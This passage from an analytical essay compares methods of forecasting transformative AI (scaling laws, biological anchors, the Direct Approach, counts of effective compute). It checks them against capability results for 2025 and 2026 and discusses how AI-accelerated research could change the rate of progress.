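Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, set out the general argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), in response to GPT-3. The strong form of the hypothesis holds that developers already have network designs that scale, and that training ever larger networks on enough varied data will keep producing more sophisticated behaviour, because such behaviour is the easiest way to lower the loss further. Branwen thought the last small reductions in loss would matter most, since a model learns spelling and grammar early and then has only harder things left to learn.

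Branwen's essay extended the curve fitted to the GPT-3 models, which gives loss as 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048), where *C* is compute in petaflop/s-days. The curve gives a loss of 1.73 nats at GPT-3's compute and 1.24 at a thousand times as much. Branwen asked what abilities another fall of nearly 30% would bring and answered that nobody knew. The hypothesis therefore predicts that more compute will bring more ability, but not when general intelligence will arrive. It assumes that the abilities people care about appear at a loss developers can reach.

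### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Her target was roughly a system that could replace people in any work they do through a computer.

Ajeya Cotra started from an estimate that the brain does about 10^15 operations a second, a figure that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred either way. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person's learning up to that age takes around 10^24 operations. This was the lowest of her biological anchors for how much computation it might take to train a transformative model. The highest, about 10^41, is an estimate of the computation done by the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history.

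Cotra gave most weight to the anchors in between. These assume a network that does about as much computation per second as the brain, and use scaling laws to estimate how much experience it needs. The estimate depends on how long it takes to get feedback on an action. If feedback takes an hour instead of a second, the network needs 3,600 times as much experience to get the same amount of feedback. Ord describes much the same difficulty for RL with million-token attempts.

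She then estimated when a developer could afford such a run, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better methods. Her median estimate was about 2050. In 2022 she revised it to about 2040.

GPT-4's estimated compute was 20 times the lowest anchor, and GPT-4 did not replace people in all remote work, so that anchor was too low for the methods of 2023. Her assumption about efficiency now looks too cautious. She expected better methods to halve the compute required every two or three years, but Ho's team later estimated that it halves every 8.4 months. Over six years, training becomes about 5 times as efficient if the compute required halves every two and a half years, and about 380 times if it halves every 8.4 months. The method also assumes that the brain is a useful guide to how much compute a machine needs, which nobody has been able to test.

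### How long a judge needs

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, in Epoch AI's *The Direct Approach* (2023), based their estimate on the model's loss. They imagined a judge who reads a text one token at a time and decides whether a person or a model wrote it. An ideal judge knows the probability that each writer would give to every token. If a person wrote the text, each token adds, on average, evidence for that conclusion equal to the model's excess loss, which is its loss minus the irreducible loss.

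If the ideal judge starts undecided and wants to be 90% sure, it needs to reach odds of nine to one, which takes 2.2 nats of evidence (the natural logarithm of 9). Chinchilla's excess loss was about 0.16 nats per token under the corrected formula, so the judge needs only about 14 tokens.

Real judges don't know these probabilities. If a person needs 50 times as much text as a judge who does (an invented figure), Chinchilla could pass for human for about 700 tokens, or roughly a page. The table extends this example with the corrected Chinchilla exponent.

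| Text the judge needs | Excess loss (nats per token) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 700 tokens | 0.16 | 6 × 10^23 (Chinchilla) |
| 1,300 tokens | 0.08 | 2 × 10^25 (estimate for GPT-4) |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.011 | 2 × 10^30 |
| 100,000 tokens | 0.0011 | 7 × 10^35 |

Ten thousand tokens is about the length of a scientific paper. The argument is that if an expert can't tell a model's papers from a scientist's, the model can do the thinking needed to write one. Epoch AI's interactive version of the method gave a median date of 2033 with its default settings.

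The result is very sensitive to its inputs. Each tenfold increase in length takes about 400,000 times as much compute, or about 3 million times as much with DeepMind's published constants, the only ones available in 2023. If the judge needs 100 times as much text as the ideal judge, rather than 50 times, the compute for a given length falls by a factor of almost 50. The third row requires a model within 0.011 nats of the floor, but the estimate of that floor changed by 0.13 nats when Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit in 2024.

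The method also assumes that a model's ability is reflected in how closely its writing resembles a person's. Barnett and Besiroglu regarded their estimate as an upper bound because a model might do a job well in a style that immediately identifies it as a machine. But the estimate could also be too low. Excess loss measures how quickly the judge recognises human text as human. When the model writes, its mistakes become part of the text it continues from, and the loss doesn't measure how quickly they build up.

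### Counting factors of ten

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a much simpler method in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and counted the factors of ten in effective compute that separated the two models. He estimated that training compute and efficiency were each growing about 3.2 times a year. At those rates, effective compute would grow tenfold every year, or about 100,000-fold in the five years after GPT-4 finished training in 2022.

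That is about as large an increase as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so he expected another jump of the same size by the end of 2027. He added the gains from what he called "unhobbling", which includes reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tool use. He considered general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and thought models would by then be able to do an AI researcher's job.

These forecasts depend on the assumption that each tenfold increase in scale produces the same gain in ability. Comparing models to students of different ages is a weak way to test this assumption, because GPT-4 knew far more law than any high-school student but was worse than most of them at remembering what happened the day before.

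### The record for 2025 and 2026

None of the four methods gives an exact prediction for these years, but each implies something about them.

| Method | What it implied for 2025 and 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling hypothesis | Larger runs keep adding abilities | The losses and abilities of the 2026 models fit this, but the biggest gains before them came at a nearly constant loss |
| Biological anchors | General replacement of remote workers very unlikely | No general replacement, though methods improved much faster than assumed |
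| Direct Approach, with the judge above | A model trained with 10^26 FLOP passes for human for under 2,000 tokens | Models finished software tasks that take a person many hours |
| Aschenbrenner's count | Models outpace many college graduates, with about 70 times GPT-4's training compute by late 2026 | Abilities kept up, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than five times GPT-4's estimated compute |

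Aschenbrenner's dates have held up best so far, although his compute figures are far from what Anthropic used. He also projected that the effective compute behind OpenAI's models would grow several thousandfold between GPT-4 and late 2026, which is hard to check. The fall in OpenAI's loss corresponds to growth of between 12-fold and 900-fold, depending on the assumed minimum possible loss, and assuming a slightly higher minimum would give his figure.

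Short-range forecasters, who extrapolated trends in ability rather than in loss, also tended to underestimate progress. Many of them use the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes one such forecast that soon looked too low. In January 2026 the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a recent speedup and guessed 24, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. This estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test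 had few long tasks left. Even so, the model solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and each of the 19 would take a person over eight hours. By March, Cotra expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, and doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that call for judgment.

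OpenAI's forecast of AI progress was too cautious. Its *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, projected very small scientific discoveries by 2026 and more significant ones by 2028, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risk, Outlines Safety Push*. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The accompanying computer-checkable proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, according to *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day.

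### Which successes came from pre-training

A forecast based on scaling can come true for other reasons. Epoch AI found that progress on its capability index sped up in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. The first speedup began five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, so the timing only roughly fits reinforcement learning as the cause. But OpenAI's loss was almost flat, so better pre-training can't have contributed much.

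These years therefore support Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling" more than his count of effective compute, and they are no evidence for a strict scaling hypothesis in which pre-training alone produces the new abilities. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki traces OpenAI's confidence in reasoning models to a research project, RLSlow, that had its first convincing results in mid-2023, just after GPT-4 came out. OpenAI was already scaling a second method while most forecasters were extrapolating from pre-training.

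The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are better evidence for pre-training. Huxiu reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when, at a loss of about 0.76, solutions suddenly began to appear one after another in the company's Slack threads. Because OpenAI was already testing its models, a recent start to testing can't explain the sudden success.

But the successful models also had newer post-training, and they solved the problems by reasoning at length. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such reasoning does not reduce the loss, so a chart of loss leaves out part of what produced the proofs. To separate the effects of pre-training and post-training, OpenAI could give GPT-4o's base model the same post-training as GPT-6.2 Astra and test both on the same open problems. If the older model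 solved almost none, most of the improvement would be due to the better base model.

It is even harder to tell how much a lower loss contributed to the Riemann proof. The proof came from a mathematician working with a different company's model, and that company measures loss in different units. Reinforcement learning also works best on mathematics that software can check. The proof shows only what the whole process, including pre-training, can now achieve.

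### What OpenAI expects next

Pachocki expects transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but gives no date. The published losses allow a rough estimate. An internal model reached 0.732 in November 2026. At the pace METR measured after February 2026, 0.156 nats a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later and 0.68 after about four months. At the earlier pace of 0.022 nats a year, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half, and 0.68 almost two and a half years. If gw is right that the rapid fall came from a backlog of research and unused compute, the actual time is probably between these estimates.

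What will happen in this range is much less clear, and Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had matched abilities to losses in advance applies here too. A forecast of unspecified "transformative capabilities" is also hard to prove wrong. Before training the model, OpenAI could make the forecast testable by naming a few tasks that every current model fails and that it expects a model with a loss of 0.69 to pass.

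The same problem came up with GPT-3. One reader calculated that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend in perplexity on a standard test text. A commenter in the discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* objected that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with that number. Both could be right, since the fall in loss was ordinary for the amount of compute, but few people had expected a model at that loss to pick up tasks from examples in its prompt.

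Pachocki also thinks "we could conceivably see a similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news. He is comparing this with the open mathematics problems, which models failed to solve for a year and then solved in quick succession. Deep learning research might follow the same pattern once models are good enough to contribute their own ideas.

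AI systems have started to contribute ideas to AI research on a small scale. Huxiu reports that one researcher who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra's pre-training credited a key insight to a discussion with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that another had an idea for an algorithm that worked only after Codex suggested a change. AI research is only partly comparable to mathematics, however, because a computer can check a proof cheaply, while a new training method has to be tested in experiments that use scarce chips, and some methods that look good in small runs fail in large ones.

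### When AI does the research

Most of these forecasts assume that training efficiency improves at a steady rate. This assumption was reasonable while people did all the research, because the number of researchers changes slowly. If AI does a growing share of the research, and better AI does it faster, the rate can rise.

Suppose efficiency triples in a year. Suppose also that each tripling improves AI systems enough to speed up research by a factor of 1.5, but that the next tripling takes 1.25 times as much research because the easy ideas are gone. Each tripling then takes five-sixths as long as the one before. If research instead speeds up by a factor of 1.25 and the next tripling takes 1.5 times as much research, each tripling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before.

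| Triplings so far | Years, steady rate | Years, research speeds up faster than it gets harder | Years, research gets harder faster than it speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 7.4 |

In the faster case, the total time never exceeds six years, however many triplings one counts. Something would have to intervene before then, such as a shortage of chips for experiments. But a fairly small change in the assumptions turns an explosion into a gradual slowdown, and a curve fitted to past losses can't show which to expect. METR's introduction to a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, notes that in some economic models, automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

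Faster research would at first have a less dramatic effect on the loss. If research went twice as fast, efficiency would grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. With compute still growing fivefold a year, the reducible loss would then fall by 49% a year instead of 38%.

Huxiu reports, from figures published by OpenAI, that the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks unaided in March 2026 and 46% in October, counting only tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours. The practical gain may have more than doubled, because people also have to check the agents' work. If ten tasks would take three hours each and checking each attempt takes half an hour, agents that complete 23% of them save 6.9 hours of work but require 5 hours of checking, a net saving of 1.9 hours. At 46%, the net saving is 8.8 hours.

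That would make a researcher about 1.4 times as fast on these tasks, which are only part of the job. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled how the other parts could limit the overall speedup. If half of a researcher's time goes on work that AI doesn't speed up, such as deciding what to try, even instant coding can at most double the output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Pachocki gives another reason for caution in *An Alien Mind*, which is that important advances in algorithms tend to go with access to compute. Agents can increase the number of ideas much faster than a company can add chips to test them.

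METR has tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic, and Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thinks AI-run research probably caused most of the speedup, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speedup towards recursive self-improvement (RSI).

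Outsiders can't properly check METR's explanation that AI-run research sped Anthropic up. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. An alternative explanation from nostalgebraist, that Anthropic was late to scale reinforcement learning (RL) on reasoning, would also produce a single doubling. A second doubling at Anthropic would favour METR's explanation, because catching up on RL can speed a company up once, while AI-run research could do so repeatedly.

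Even a strong feedback loop wouldn't prove the original argument from scaling. It would make step 3 easier, because efficiency could keep rising when text or money ran short, but it wouldn't show which abilities come with a lower loss. And if AI researchers found something better than next-token prediction, general intelligence might arrive without anyone having predicted it from the pre-training curve.

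### Work that is hard to check

Huxiu reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, concluded from the Riemann proof that models are already clever enough to automate all AI research, which he considers intellectually much easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis. In his view, models still lack knowledge of each field, the engineering to connect them to it, and experiments.

METR's November tests are hard to reconcile with this view. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is an ordinary part of AI research, and had its own researchers score them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are easier than the Riemann hypothesis by any normal standard, but no program can check a model's work on them within seconds.

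Wang could reply that these failures reflect missing context, since METR's staff know what their organisation needs and a model doesn't. That would be easy to test by giving the models METR's internal notes and past evaluations. Some of the gap probably comes from how developers train models. Pachocki writes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify.

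He also points out that AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, if it surpasses enough of them. This is a good reason to take his forecasts seriously, but general intelligence is a higher standard because it has to include most of the work that is hard to measure. A forecaster could correctly predict an avalanche in pre-training research in 2027 and still be wrong about general intelligence.

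Cotra has suggested how skill at checkable tasks might extend to larger ones. People usually divide a year's work into pieces of a few days or weeks, so agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts that this would fully work. Splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. Someone must also decide which pieces are worth doing, and METR found models weakest at that kind of judgment.
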